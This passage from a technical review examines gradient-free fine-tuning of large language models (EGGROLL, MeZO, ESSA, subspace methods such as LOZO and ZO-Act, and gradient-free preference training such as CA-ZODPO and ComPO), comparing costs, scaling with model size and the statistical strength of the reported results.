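The compute-heavy multiplication by *M* is the same for every copy, so the GPU can do it for all of them together. The second term needs only a dot product and a rescaled vector. EGGROLL reached up to 91% of the speed of ordinary inference and was over 100 times faster than plain ES for models with billions of weights when populations were large. Each perturbation has a very simple structure, but an update sums many of them, so it can still change each matrix in any direction.

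Sarkar and colleagues mainly tested EGGROLL on RWKV-7, a family of recurrent language models, which keep a fixed-size summary of the preceding text. A transformer, the usual design, stores more data as the text grows, which leaves less memory for perturbed copies. Given the same time on one GPU, EGGROLL reached 35% on Countdown with a 1.5-billion-weight model, while GRPO reached 23%. With a 7-billion-weight model, EGGROLL also beat GRPO on GSM8K, generating 8,192 responses at once while GRPO could fit only 256. On Qwen transformers, the two methods performed about equally. In Korotyshova and colleagues' Countdown test, EGGROLL did much worse than ESSA.

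The largest EGGROLL run trained a model of 14 billion weights for 12 hours on 32 GPUs. The model's accuracy rose from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 AIME. The AIME has 30 questions a year, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. On HMMT, a harder competition, accuracy rose only from 11% to 13%.

Sarkar and colleagues report no GRPO baseline at this size because, they say, the Adam optimiser needed too much memory. At 16 bytes per weight, the weights, gradient and optimiser data would take 224 GB, which is too much for one GPU but could be split across 32. The run shows that ES can improve a model of this size, but not how it compares with first-order training.

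Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL's largest population, 1,048,576, to train a much smaller model from scratch to predict text. The model reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by backpropagation with plain SGD, but its training took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. A population of two, similar to MeZO's single pair, did much worse. Populations of a few dozen are enough to fine-tune much larger models, which fits the view that pretraining makes gradient-free search easier.

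Sarkar and colleagues also prove that, as the number of weights *d* grows, the average ES update approaches the true gradient if the noise scale ε shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt d$. If ε shrinks more slowly, the average update can grow without limit, even for some smooth functions. The theorem assumes that the length of the weight vector does not grow with *d*. It describes an average over infinitely many perturbations, so it does not give the population size that a run needs.

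The $1/\sqrt d$ scaling suggests caution about reusing settings on larger models. Qiu and colleagues succeeded with a single noise scale between 0.5 and 8 billion weights, but $1/\sqrt d$ falls by a factor of only 4 over that range. It falls by a further factor of 11 between 8 billion and a trillion weights.

### The runs side by side

The next table lists the main runs on models with at least 7 billion weights, plus the smaller models in Qiu and colleagues' comparison.

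| Run | Model size (weights) | Values trained | Task | Reward or loss | Baseline | Did size alone vary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malladi and colleagues | 13 billion | All weights, or LoRA or prefix weights | 11 language tasks | Cross-entropy | First-order training with Adam | No |
| Malladi and colleagues | 30 and 66 billion | All weights, or prefix weights | 6 language tasks | Cross-entropy | No first-order baseline | Nearly |
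| Qiu and colleagues | 0.5 to 8 billion | All weights | Countdown | Score for the final answer | PPO and GRPO | Nearly, within each family |
| Qiu and colleagues | 7 billion | All weights | Mathematics | Score for the final answer | Published reinforcement learning models | No |
| Korotyshova and colleagues | 32 billion | 4,096 | Mathematics | Correct answers | LoRA-GRPO | No |
| Korotyshova and colleagues | 72 billion | 2,560 | Mathematics | Correct answers | LoRA-GRPO | No |
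| Sarkar and colleagues | 7 billion | All weights | GSM8K | Correct answers | GRPO | No |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 14 billion | All weights | Mathematics | Correct answers | None | No |

Together, the runs make a slowdown proportional to the number of weights unlikely, at least on these tasks and up to a few tens of billions of weights. If the slowdown grows as a power of the number of weights, the results are consistent with an exponent of 0 or a small positive one. With an exponent of 0.3, the slowdown would slightly more than double between 0.5 and 7 billion weights, and better pretrained abilities could easily hide that. Between 7 billion and a trillion weights, it would grow by another factor of 4.4.

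### What the runs cost

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a first-order step takes about as much as three forward passes, or four with gradient checkpointing. The computation for Malladi and colleagues' 625 first-order steps therefore equalled 1,875 to 2,500 forward passes, while MeZO's 20,000 steps required 40,000. For equal batch sizes, MeZO needed 16 to 21 times as much computation.

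Malladi and colleagues nevertheless found that MeZO took only half as many GPU-hours as first-order training on the model with 30 billion weights. With equal batches, this means their first-order run used its GPUs over 30 times less efficiently. First-order training at this size has to spread its data over several GPUs, which then spend time exchanging data, while MeZO fits on one. A laboratory with a well-optimised training system is unlikely to get the same saving.

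The memory savings are more dependable. On one 80 GB GPU, MeZO could train a model with 30 billion weights, while Adam could train one with only 2.7 billion. On OPT-13B, backpropagation took six times as much memory as inference even when training only LoRA or prefix weights, because it still has to store many of the activations.

Gradient-free methods can also work directly on compressed weights. Korotyshova and colleagues stored the 72-billion-weight model at 4 bits per weight, so a perturbed copy fitted on one GPU, while LoRA-GRPO had to split the model across four. In a test on a 32-billion-weight model, 4-bit storage lowered ESSA's final accuracy from 84.5% to 83.4%. A 7-billion-weight model could no longer solve any GSM8K problems after compression to 8-bit integers. Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned it with EGGROLL, after which it could solve some of them again.

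In reinforcement learning, gradient-free and gradient-based methods both spend much of their time generating responses. Korotyshova and colleagues timed each part of a training step for a 32-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs.

| Part of the step | ESSA | LoRA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Generating responses | 189 seconds | 188 seconds |
| Backward pass | none | 37 seconds |
| Exchanging gradients | none | 31 seconds |
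| Everything else | 47 seconds | 106 seconds |
| Total | 236 seconds | 361 seconds |

Removing the backward pass and the exchange of gradients would shorten the LoRA-GRPO step by only about 19%. On 128 GPUs, ESSA still reached 83.5% on MATH500 in 20 minutes, 7.8 times faster than LoRA-GRPO, which took 153 minutes. On 16 GPUs, it was only 1.9 times faster. LoRA-GRPO used the same batch of 512 prompts on every cluster, too few to keep 128 GPUs busy, so its total compute rose from 105 GPU-hours on 16 GPUs to 326 on 128. ESSA used between 33 and 59 GPU-hours on every cluster, about a third to a half of what the most efficient LoRA-GRPO run used.

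ESSA's advantage also depends on responses being easy to score. To reach the same accuracy on 16 GPUs, it generated and scored about 623,000 responses, compared with 205,000 for LoRA-GRPO. In the IFEval experiment, it scored 14 times as many. The extra scoring takes little work when a short program can check the answer, but much more when the judge is a large reward model or a person.

Gradient-free training could also use hardware that a laboratory already has for serving its models, because it does not need the fast connections that first-order training uses to share gradients. Li and Ding found that a complete step takes barely longer than the inference it contains. Like EGGROLL's 91%, this is a measurement of speed, and the cost of a whole run also depends on the slowdown factor.

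Gradient-free fine-tuning therefore most clearly benefits people who can run a model but lack the memory to train it with backpropagation. A laboratory that has enough memory stands to gain most when rewards have no usable gradient and take little compute to evaluate, because ES has matched or beaten some reinforcement learning baselines in that setting. It stands to gain much less with a smooth loss such as cross-entropy or the DPO loss, where the gradient-free version would need more computation for the same improvement even if its slowdown did not grow with model size.

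## Whether restricting the search to a subspace removes the size problem

If noise grows with the number of directions that gradient-free training perturbs, perturbing fewer directions should reduce it. Several methods therefore confine their perturbations to a subspace of *k* directions instead of all *d*, but they miss any improvement outside that subspace.

### What a subspace gains and loses

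Let *P* be a matrix whose *k* orthonormal columns span the subspace. The perturbation is *Pz*, where *z* now contains only *k* random numbers. The two-point estimate then has mean $PP^{\top}g$, the part of the gradient *g* inside the subspace, and expected squared length $(k+2)\,\|P^{\top}g\|^2$. The noise therefore depends on *k* instead of *d*, as Yu and colleagues proved for quadratic losses.

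Write *c* for the share of the gradient's squared length that lies inside the subspace. If all directions are equally curved, the slowdown factor is

$$\frac{k+2}{c}.$$

In a model with *d* weights, a random subspace of *k* dimensions contains, on average, a share *k*/*d* of the squared gradient, so the slowdown is still a factor of about *d*. With 1.5 billion weights and a million random directions, the noise falls by a factor of 1,500, but so does the squared gradient within the subspace. A low effective rank changes this little, because a random subspace also contains only a share *k*/*d* of the total curvature.

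### Random subspaces and sparse subsets

Yu and colleagues' method, SubZero, perturbs each weight matrix by $UZV^{\top}$. *U* and *V* have *r* random columns each, and *Z* is an *r* × *r* matrix of random numbers, so *k* is *r*² times the number of weight matrices. SubZero draws a new *Z* at every step but keeps *U* and *V* for many steps.

*Enhancing Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning for Language Models with Low-Rank Structures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LOZO, which uses the simpler product $UV^{\top}$. It draws a new *U* at every step and a new *V* every 50 or 100 steps. While *V* stays fixed, LOZO searches over *r* numbers for each row of the weight matrix.

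The convergence theorems for both methods still contain *d*. SubZero needs a number of steps proportional to *d* to reach a given accuracy, even though the noise within its subspace depends only on *k*. *Elucidating Subspace Perturbation in Zeroth-Order Optimization* reports that random low-rank subspaces, random subsets of weights and random blocks of weights all overlap equally, on average, with the curved directions of the loss, so they should converge at similar rates. The paper's own method, which perturbs one block of weights at a time, ran up to 2.77 times faster than MeZO on OPT-13B because it moved less data, but it needed about as many steps.

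How long a method keeps its subspace matters more than this theory suggests. With LOZO at rank 2, OPT-1.3B reached 93.0% on sentiment classification (SST-2) when *V* changed every 50 steps, but 55.0% when it changed at every step. Keeping one subspace for too long also lowers scores. SubZero scored between 71.8% and 74.0% when it changed subspace every 1,000 steps, and between 68.6% and 71.1% when it kept the same one for all 20,000 steps.

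Sparse MeZO perturbs only the weights it identifies as sensitive, instead of drawing its subspace at random. These weights could contain more than a share *k*/*d* of the gradient. Other groups' tests show little benefit. In *ZO-Act* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Sparse MeZO's average score over six language tasks is within 0.3 points of MeZO's on both Llama-3-8B and OPT-13B. In Yu and colleagues' tests on OPT-13B, it beat MeZO by 5.4 points on the entailment task RTE but lost by 10.8 on the missing-name task ReCoRD.

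### Subspaces taken from activations

The forward pass itself contains information about where the gradient lies. A linear layer multiplies its input activations *X*, with one row per token, by a weight matrix *W* to give the output *Y* = *XW*. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_W L=X^{\top}\,\nabla_Y L .$$

Every column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of *X*, so it lies in the span of the input activations. For example, if a layer's third input is zero for every token in a batch, the weights attached to that input don't affect the output, so their gradient is zero.

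A batch often has more tokens than the layer has inputs, and the activations may then span the whole input space. The methods therefore keep only the *r* directions in which the activations are strongest. When Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 in *AGZO*, ten directions contained almost all of the gradient in most layers.

AGZO recomputes these directions for each batch during the forward pass, then discards the activations. ZO-Act, Dong and colleagues' method, computes them once from a calibration batch and keeps them fixed. It writes the new weights as $W+V_rB$, where the columns of $V_r$ are the chosen directions, and trains only *B*. Because *B* is small, ZO-Act can use the Adam optimiser without much extra memory.

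Lin and colleagues compared several gradient estimates with the true gradient on a small GPT-2 model. The average cosine similarity was 0.0124 for AGZO, 0.0015 for MeZO and 0.0014 for LOZO. LOZO's random low-rank directions were no better aligned than MeZO's, as the calculation above predicts, while AGZO's average cosine was about eight times MeZO's.

If all directions were equally curved, progress per step would grow with the square of the cosine, and AGZO would learn nearly 70 times as fast as MeZO. But its accuracy gain on Qwen3-4B averages only 0.9 points over seven tasks. A likely reason is that the directions AGZO leaves out are nearly flat. A perturbation at right angles to all of a layer's activations doesn't change the layer's output on that batch, so it does little harm when MeZO includes it.

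ZO-Act's gains are larger. The table gives average scores on the same six language tasks.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|
| MeZO | 76.3 | 71.8 |
| ZO-Act with plain gradient steps | 84.7 | 73.4 |
| ZO-Act with Adam | 85.7 | 76.8 |
| First-order training with Adam | 88.3 | 85.0 |

On OPT-13B, most of ZO-Act's gain over MeZO came from Adam. ZO-Act also averages eight perturbations per step, and Dong and colleagues took the MeZO scores from another paper, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the subspace.

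Yu and colleagues had also tried to build SubZero's subspace from activations, but accuracy on three models was only 51.5% to 53.1%, close to chance on these two-class tasks. Random subspaces gave 74.0% to 94.5%. Yu and colleagues blamed the activations' dependence on the batch. AGZO and ZO-Act show that activations can work, but the implementation details matter.

### Does *k* stay fixed as models grow?

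A rank-*r* activation subspace leaves *r* free parameters for each output of each linear layer, so the total for a model is *r* times the sum of its linear layers' output widths. The next table gives this total for two models, calculated from their published configurations. Each block has seven linear layers.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 28 | 80 |
| Width of query, attention output and down layers | 1,536 each | 8,192 each |
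| Width of key and value layers | 256 each | 1,024 each |
| Width of gate and up layers | 8,960 each | 29,568 each |
| Total output width per block | 23,040 | 85,760 |
| *k* | 645,120 × *r* | 6,860,800 × *r* |
| All weights | 1.54 billion | 72.7 billion |

Between these models, *k* grows 10.6-fold while the number of weights grows 47-fold. If the slowdown were proportional to *k*, and the subspace always held the same share of the gradient, the slowdown would grow with the number of weights raised to the power of about 0.6 instead of 1. Going from 1.5 billion to a trillion weights would then multiply the slowdown by about 50 instead of 667. The exponent depends on how much of a model's growth is in width and how much is in depth. Doubling the width of every layer doubles *k* and quadruples the number of weights, while doubling the number of layers doubles both.

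Other subspaces grow more slowly, but a small *k* does not by itself remove the size problem. At a fixed rank, SubZero's *k* grows only 2.9-fold between the two models because it depends on the number of matrices, not their width. However, the share of the gradient in a random subspace of this size falls about 16-fold, which cancels the advantage. ESSA avoids this problem by first finding useful directions with first-order training, then searching only a few thousand singular values.

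Even at rank one, *k* is about 1.4 million for Llama-3-8B. If all these directions were equally curved, ZO-Act would need over a hundred thousand times as many steps as first-order training and could hardly have come within three points of its score. The subspace must therefore also have only a few directions that matter, so *k* greatly overstates the slowdown.

### The best rank

Three groups varied the rank and measured accuracy on classification tasks.

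| Method, model and task | Accuracy by rank |
|---|---|
| ZO-Act, Llama-3-8B, RTE | 87.0% at 1, 83.0% at 32, 84.5% at 128, 80.9% at 256 |
| ZO-Act, OPT-13B, RTE | 74.0% at 1, 68.2% at 32, 71.6% at 128, 72.6% at 256 |
| AGZO, Qwen3-0.6B, SST-2 | 87.7% at 1, 87.0% at 4, 86.3% at 16 |
| LOZO, OPT-1.3B, SST-2 | 88.1% at 1, 93.0% at 2, 91.3% at 4, 88.5% at 8 |

Both activation-based methods did best at rank one. The slowdown formula explains why. Suppose the strongest activation direction contains 30% of the squared gradient and the 16 strongest together contain 90%. Going from rank 1 to rank 16 multiplies *k* by 16 but *c* by only 3, so the slowdown grows more than fivefold. As long as the first direction contains the largest share, adding others makes the estimate noisier relative to its useful part. The additional directions help only by allowing improvements that the first direction cannot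 produce.

The differences are small compared with the changes in *k*. Raising ZO-Act's rank from 1 to 256 on Llama-3-8B multiplied *k* by 256 and lowered the score by 6.1 points. The results on OPT-13B don't fall steadily, and the usual RTE evaluation set has only 277 questions, so sampling error alone is two to three points. Raising SubZero's rank from 32 to 128 multiplied *k* by 16, and accuracy rose from 73.6% to 74.0%.

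The best rank also depends on the method and the numerical format. Rank one was too low for LOZO's random directions, and Dong and colleagues used rank 32 for Llama-3-8B with its weights compressed to 4 bits.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the trade-off in *AR1-ZO*. A rank-*r* LoRA update is a sum of *r* rank-one matrices, and AR1-ZO perturbs one of them in each update per step. The noise in a step no longer depends on *r*, but the method needs *r* steps to perturb every matrix, so coverage is slower at higher ranks.

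None of these papers reports the best rank for several sizes of one model family. Lin and colleagues used rank one for Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion weights but tried other ranks only on the smallest. Dong and colleagues varied the rank on one Llama model and one OPT model. The AR1-ZO experiments used rank 64 on all four models. The exponent of 0.6 assumes that the rank stays fixed as models grow. If the best rank instead had to rise in proportion to layer width, *k* would grow as fast as the number of weights, and the subspace would no longer reduce the effect of size.

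### Was the number of directions the bottleneck?

Malladi and colleagues found similar speeds for full training, LoRA and prefix tuning, which suggests that training fewer values does not remove the size problem. Yu and colleagues' results for MeZO on OPT-1.3B also suggest this. On SST-2, MeZO reached 92.3% with all the weights, 92.8% with LoRA and 91.6% with prefix tuning. It did worst with prompt tuning, which trains only a few vectors added to the input, reaching 85.9% compared with 90.7% for first-order training. That gap of 4.8 points was larger than the 0.9-point gap with all the weights, so training fewer values did not bring MeZO closer to first-order training in this case.

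Results at several model sizes provide another test. If noise hurts MeZO more as models grow, and subspace methods remove that handicap, their lead over MeZO should widen. The table gives their average leads in points, calculated from the published scores.

| Comparison | Tasks | Model sizes (billions of weights) | Lead at each size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOZO over MeZO, OPT | 6 | 13, 30, 66 | 2.2, 1.4, 1.0 |
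| LOZO over MeZO, LLaMA | 1 | 7, 13, 70 | 1.7, 0.4, 0.0 |
| AGZO over MeZO, Qwen3 | 7 | 0.6, 4 | 3.0, 0.9 |
| AR1-ZO over MeZO with LoRA, OPT | 6 | 2.7, 13 | 5.1, 1.9 |
| AR1-ZO over MeZO with LoRA, Qwen3 | 6 | 1.7, 32 | 6.6, 3.1 |

In every row, the lead from searching a subspace shrinks as models get larger. Larger models may have less room to improve on these tasks, so the trend does not prove that subspaces become less useful. But it gives no evidence that subspaces remove a problem that grows with model size.

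The leads are also small compared with differences in how well each group tuned its baseline. Three of these papers report MeZO scores of 66.1%, 68.1% and 74.4% for OPT-13B on BoolQ, a yes-or-no question task. LOZO's score of 71.9% is higher than the MeZO score in its own paper but lower than the one in Yu and colleagues' paper.

Training speed is more informative than final accuracy, but there are fewer measurements of it. On a word-meaning task with OPT-66B, Chen and colleagues found that LOZO reached the same training loss as MeZO in half as many epochs. This is far less than the several-thousandfold speedup that LOZO's smaller *k* would bring if the number of directions determined the speed.

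## What has been shown for gradient-free preference training

Gradient-free training has improved models of up to 72 billion weights on tasks with checkable answers. The evidence on training with human preferences comes from smaller models. The largest one with full published results appears to have 9 billion weights, and the gradient-free method changed only its output layer, after first-order methods had done most of the training.

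### Searching where the two responses differ

CA-ZODPO, which Huang and Galatolo published in November 2026, puts the DPO loss into the two-point formula. Like AGZO, it takes its search subspace from the model's activations, but it uses the difference between the activations for the preferred and rejected responses. This is meant to avoid searching along random directions in weight space, most of which have little to do with what separates the two responses.

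For each linear layer, let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the layer's input activations on the preferred and rejected sequences, with one column per token. CA-ZODPO subtracts $H_l$ from $H_w$ column by column and adds one more column, the difference between the two averages. It then finds the *r* strongest directions of the result. If these directions are the columns of *A*, the perturbation of the layer's weights is

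$$\Delta=\frac{RA^{\top}}{\sqrt r},$$

where *R* is a matrix of random numbers with *r* columns. Suppose a layer has three inputs, whose activations are (2, 1, 0.5) on the preferred response and (2, 0, 0.5) on the rejected one. The difference is (0, 1, 0), so the method perturbs only the weights attached to the second input. At rank 4, the linear layers of a model with 1.5 billion weights have about 2.6 million directions left to search.

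The chain rule places the gradient in the span of the activations, but not in the span of their differences. For one preference pair, the layer's DPO gradient is proportional to $D_wH_w^{\top}-D_lH_l^{\top}$, where $D_w$ and $D_l$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the layer's outputs. This equals

$$\tfrac12(D_w+D_l)(H_w-H_l)^{\top}+\tfrac12(D_w-D_l)(H_w+H_l)^{\top},$$

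and only the first term is sure to lie in the span of the differences. The two sequences also share a prompt, whose activations cancel in the subtraction even though the loss depends on how the model processes the prompt. The case for using differences is therefore empirical. To test it, Huang and Galatolo built a "plain" variant that takes the strongest directions from both sets of activations together.

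The training loss was least stable with a rank-1 subspace, still drifted upward somewhat at rank 2, and was steadier at ranks 4 and 8. AGZO and ZO-Act did best at rank 1 on classification, so preference training may need more directions than classification does. If the required rank also rises with model size, the subspace will help larger models less.

### What 500 prompts can establish

Huang and Galatolo fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of about 160,000 human comparisons of assistant responses. They then trained this SFT model separately with first-order DPO, MeZO on the DPO loss, and CA-ZODPO. Each resulting model answered 500 test prompts. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct compared the answers in pairs, judging each pair in both orders, and a win counted only if the two verdicts agreed.

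To work out the sampling error, score each prompt as 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. If *w* and *l* are the shares of wins and losses, the margin *w* − *l* has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{w+l-(w-l)^2}{500}} ,$$

which is about 3.5 percentage points for most of these comparisons. The table adds the resulting 95% intervals to the published results.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses | Margin (95% interval) |
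|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeZO against SFT | 25.8% | 36.8% | 37.4% | −11.6 (−18.5 to −4.7) |
| CA-ZODPO against SFT | 34.6% | 36.8% | 28.6% | +6.0 (−0.9 to +12.9) |
| First-order DPO against SFT | 26.6% | 55.0% | 18.4% | +8.2 (+2.4 to +14.0) |
| CA-ZODPO against first-order DPO | 34.2% | 32.8% | 33.0% | +1.2 (−6.0 to +8.4) |
| CA-ZODPO against MeZO | 40.8% | 32.0% | 27.2% | +13.6 (+6.5 to +20.7) |
| CA-ZODPO against the plain variant | 35.4% | 32.8% | 31.8% | +3.6 (−3.6 to +10.8) |

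CA-ZODPO's lead over MeZO is well outside sampling error, and so is MeZO's deficit against the SFT model. CA-ZODPO's lead over the SFT model could be sampling error, since a gap at least this large would appear about 9% of the time if the two models were equally good. The contrastive subspace's advantage over the plain one is only about one standard error. The plain variant clearly beat MeZO (37.2% to 28.6%), so there is better evidence for using activations than for using their differences.

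The interval behind "level with first-order DPO" runs from trailing by 6 points to leading by 8. Narrowing it to 3 points either way would take about 2,900 prompts, and the HH-RLHF test set has about 8,000.

A smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, favoured CA-ZODPO over the SFT model by 34.2% to 26.4%, a lead of more than two standard errors. But it judged the same answers as the larger judge, and both judges come from the same family as the model that wrote those answers, so this is not an independent replication.

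The intervals also leave out variation between training runs. Huang and Galatolo report one result per method, and a different random seed would have changed the perturbations and therefore the model. If the margin varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of CA-ZODPO's lead over SFT would rise from 3.5 to 4.6 points. Tuning may also have affected the comparison, because the ranges Huang and Galatolo searched allow 144 combinations of settings for CA-ZODPO and only 9 for MeZO.

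The first-order baseline may also have been weak, which would make it easier to match. Its answers tied with the SFT model's in 55% of comparisons, while the two gradient-free methods tied in 37%. This suggests that first-order DPO changed the model's behaviour relatively little, perhaps because of a low learning rate or a short run. Huang and Galatolo give search ranges for the gradient-free methods but none for first-order DPO.

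### One-bit comparisons on models of 3 to 9 billion weights

DPO can make a preferred response less likely, especially when the model gives the rejected response a similar probability. *ComPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a gradient-free method for such pairs, and Chen and colleagues extended it in September 2026. In their main DPO experiments, they run DPO on the pairs whose log-probabilities differ by more than 3, then use ComPO on the rest. One ComPO step works as follows.

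1. Add a small random perturbation to the output layer and check whether the preferred response has become more likely and the rejected one less likely. Do this 1,600 to 1,800 times, always starting from the current weights.
2. Add up the perturbations, with a plus sign for each success and a minus sign for each failure.
3. Rescale the sum to length 1 and set its small entries to zero. On Mistral-7B this leaves about 1.5 million weights to change, or 0.02% of the model.
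4. Move the weights in this direction, by a distance proportional to the share of successes. Skip the update if the share is 20% or less.

A small random perturbation succeeds with probability φ/2π, where φ is the angle between the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. This probability is 25% if the gradients are at right angles. On ten pairs with Mistral-7B, the success rate ranged from 15% to 37% and averaged 24%.

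Before the small entries are removed, ComPO's average step points along $a/\|a\|-b/\|b\|$, whereas a DPO step on the same pair points along *a* − *b*. Suppose *a* has length 1, *b* has length 2 and the angle between them is 45 degrees. The DPO step changes the preferred response's log-probability in proportion to 1 − 2 cos 45°, or −0.41, so the response becomes less likely. ComPO's average step changes it in proportion to 1 − cos 45°, or +0.29, so the response becomes more likely.

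A first-order method could take the same step as ComPO by computing both gradients and rescaling each to length 1. Chen and colleagues' main experiments don't include this baseline, so ComPO's gains over DPO may come from a better step direction rather than from avoiding gradients.

The next table shows those gains on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares each response with one from a fixed baseline. The scores are win rates adjusted for response length. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses in the first five rows, and GPT-4.1 judged those in the last three. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference model.

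| Model | First-order method | First-order method alone | With ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | DPO | 24.1% | 26.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 32.6% | 35.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SimPO | 40.2% | 42.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SimPO | 48.7% | 49.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | SimPO | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | DPO | 11.7% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | DPO | 15.3% | 16.2% |
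| Gemma-3-4B-it | DPO | 38.3% | 40.0% |

Every model improved, but the gains may be smaller than they look. The 26.2% in the first row matches the best of five runs that Chen and colleagues report elsewhere for the same settings. Those runs have a mean of 25.0% and a standard deviation of 0.9, so the average gain over DPO is about 0.9 points instead of 2. The same model's score on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, fell from 14.4% to 10.5%. Chen and colleagues suggest the fall may be due to the model's shorter responses, since Arena-Hard does not adjust for length.

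The 2026 extension samples responses from the current model to measure how far it has drifted from the reference model, and takes smaller steps when the drift is too large. It also returns to pairs that recently produced an update. These additions raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 16.2% to 18.6% and Gemma-3-4B-it from 40.0% to 42.6%.

ComPO's runs also bear on the noise argument. Mistral-7B's output layer has 131 million weights. Before the small entries are removed, the estimate from 1,600 perturbations has a cosine of at most about 0.0035 with the direction it is meant to find, which was apparently enough. Also perturbing the feed-forward layers in two blocks almost doubled the number of weights searched, to 250 million. With the same number of perturbations, the mean score rose from 25.0% to 26.0%. If the number of weights were the main obstacle, the score should have fallen, though the difference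 is only about one standard deviation.

ComPO used substantial compute to train on only 100 preference pairs in these runs. At the reported speed of 600 perturbations in 50 seconds on 30 GPUs, 100 steps with 1,600 perturbations each take about 3.7 hours, or 110 GPU-hours.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the number of comparisons can grow only logarithmically with the number of weights. The theorem assumes that a small share of the weights dominates the gradient, and that a perturbation passes the two-part test exactly when it improves a smooth hidden objective. Under the second assumption, about half of all very small perturbations should pass wherever that objective has a nonzero gradient. The measured success rate was 24%, so the theorem does not describe these runs.

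### Training against a reward model

Another approach is to train a reward model on human preferences and use its scores. *Visualising Policy-Reward Interplay to Inform Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation of Large Language Models* (Galatolo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) did this with Llama-3.2-1B, training only LoRA weights. Its method, ZOPrO, applies the two-point estimate to a reinforcement learning objective. Early in each training round, the perturbations mostly follow the change that the previous round made to the model, and later in the round they become mostly random.

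ZOPrO also removes the part of each random direction that lies along the reward model's latest update, because the two models' updates turned out to be nearly perpendicular. This can have almost no effect, since it excludes one direction out of millions, and unrelated vectors in such a large space are nearly perpendicular anyway.

The table gives the change in average reward over one round of training and how long that round took on four GPUs. RLOO, like PPO, is a first-order reinforcement learning method.

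| Task | ZOPrO | RLOO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | +0.25 in 80 minutes | +0.50 in 5 hours | −0.40 in 5.5 hours |
| Summarisation | +0.17 in 14 minutes | +0.15 in 42 minutes | +0.70 in 49 minutes |
| Translation | +0.15 in 6 minutes | +0.20 in 36 minutes | +0.11 in 75 minutes |

ZOPrO gained more reward per minute than RLOO on all three tasks and used less memory at its peak (12 GB versus 18.5 GB). But faster early gains do not show that it would reach the same final reward. PPO's reward fell on the conversation task, which suggests a problem with that baseline. Galatolo and colleagues did not compare the models' answers with each other or run plain MeZO, so we cannot use their results to rank gradient-free methods.

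The main evidence at 7 and 8 billion weights comes from ESSA, which Korotyshova and colleagues also used to train Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with reward models. On HH-RLHF, ESSA earned a higher reward than LoRA-GRPO. When GPT-4o compared answers from models trained with the two methods, it preferred each method's answers in 12% of cases and judged the remaining 76% ties. ESSA therefore did at least as well as this first-order baseline, but its higher reward did not lead GPT-4o to prefer its answers overall.

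*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) evolved a population of 32 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B over 50 generations, selecting for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. With equal compute, the median scores over 30 runs on the preference benchmark RewardBench were 75.5% for EvoPref and 74.9% for DPO. The other studies used far fewer runs.

The differences are small, though, and the main comparison omits the untuned model's score, so it is unclear how much any of the methods improved it. Some of the tests also overlap with training. Guo and colleagues selected adapters partly on 100 TruthfulQA questions and then tested them on all 817. They also used the same safety classifier for selection and the safety test. They mention similar trends in preliminary runs at 13 billion weights but give no figures.

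### Asking people to compare perturbed models

*Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) studies training without a reward model or stored preference pairs. Its algorithm perturbs the policy, generates one output from the original policy and one from the perturbed policy, and asks a panel of raters which is better. It then estimates the difference in reward from the share of votes by inverting the logistic function (or another model of how people choose), and uses this estimate in place of a difference between losses.

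The experiment trained a simulated agent, not a language model. The agent moved around a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves in each, which gives 100 trainable numbers. It reached an average return of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for PPO and 1.71 for an online version of DPO. But each update used 1,000 pairs of trajectories with 1,000 simulated raters per pair, or a million judgments.

Small perturbations are hard to evaluate because they change quality only slightly. If a perturbation raises the reward by 0.01, raters prefer the perturbed model's output 50.25% of the time. Distinguishing this from 50% by two standard errors takes 160,000 votes. The estimate then divides any error in the votes by the perturbation scale, so smaller perturbations make the problem worse. Zhang and Ying therefore use larger perturbations than the usual theory recommends.

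The upper bound on the number of human judgments grows as $d^8$, where *d* is the number of weights, so doubling the number of weights multiplies the bound by 256. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the number actually needed may be far lower, but the bound does not support using the method on language models of any size.

### Which findings could carry over

The table summarizes each study's evidence, at the model sizes tested, on whether training works, how the methods rank, how large the gap to first-order training is, and what settings and resource use are typical.

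| Study | Model size (weights) | Values trained | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Galatolo | 1.5 billion | All weights, within activation subspaces | A ranking, with CA-ZODPO above MeZO. Weak evidence that training works and that the gap to DPO is small |
| Chen and colleagues | 3 to 9 billion | Mostly the output layer | Training works as an addition to DPO or SimPO |
| Galatolo and colleagues | 1 billion | LoRA weights | Training works, judged by reward alone. Time and memory for one round |
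| Korotyshova and colleagues | 7 and 8 billion | A few thousand singular values | Training works, judged by reward. A small gap to LoRA-GRPO |
| Guo and colleagues | 7 billion | LoRA weights | A ranking of evolutionary methods. A small gap to DPO |
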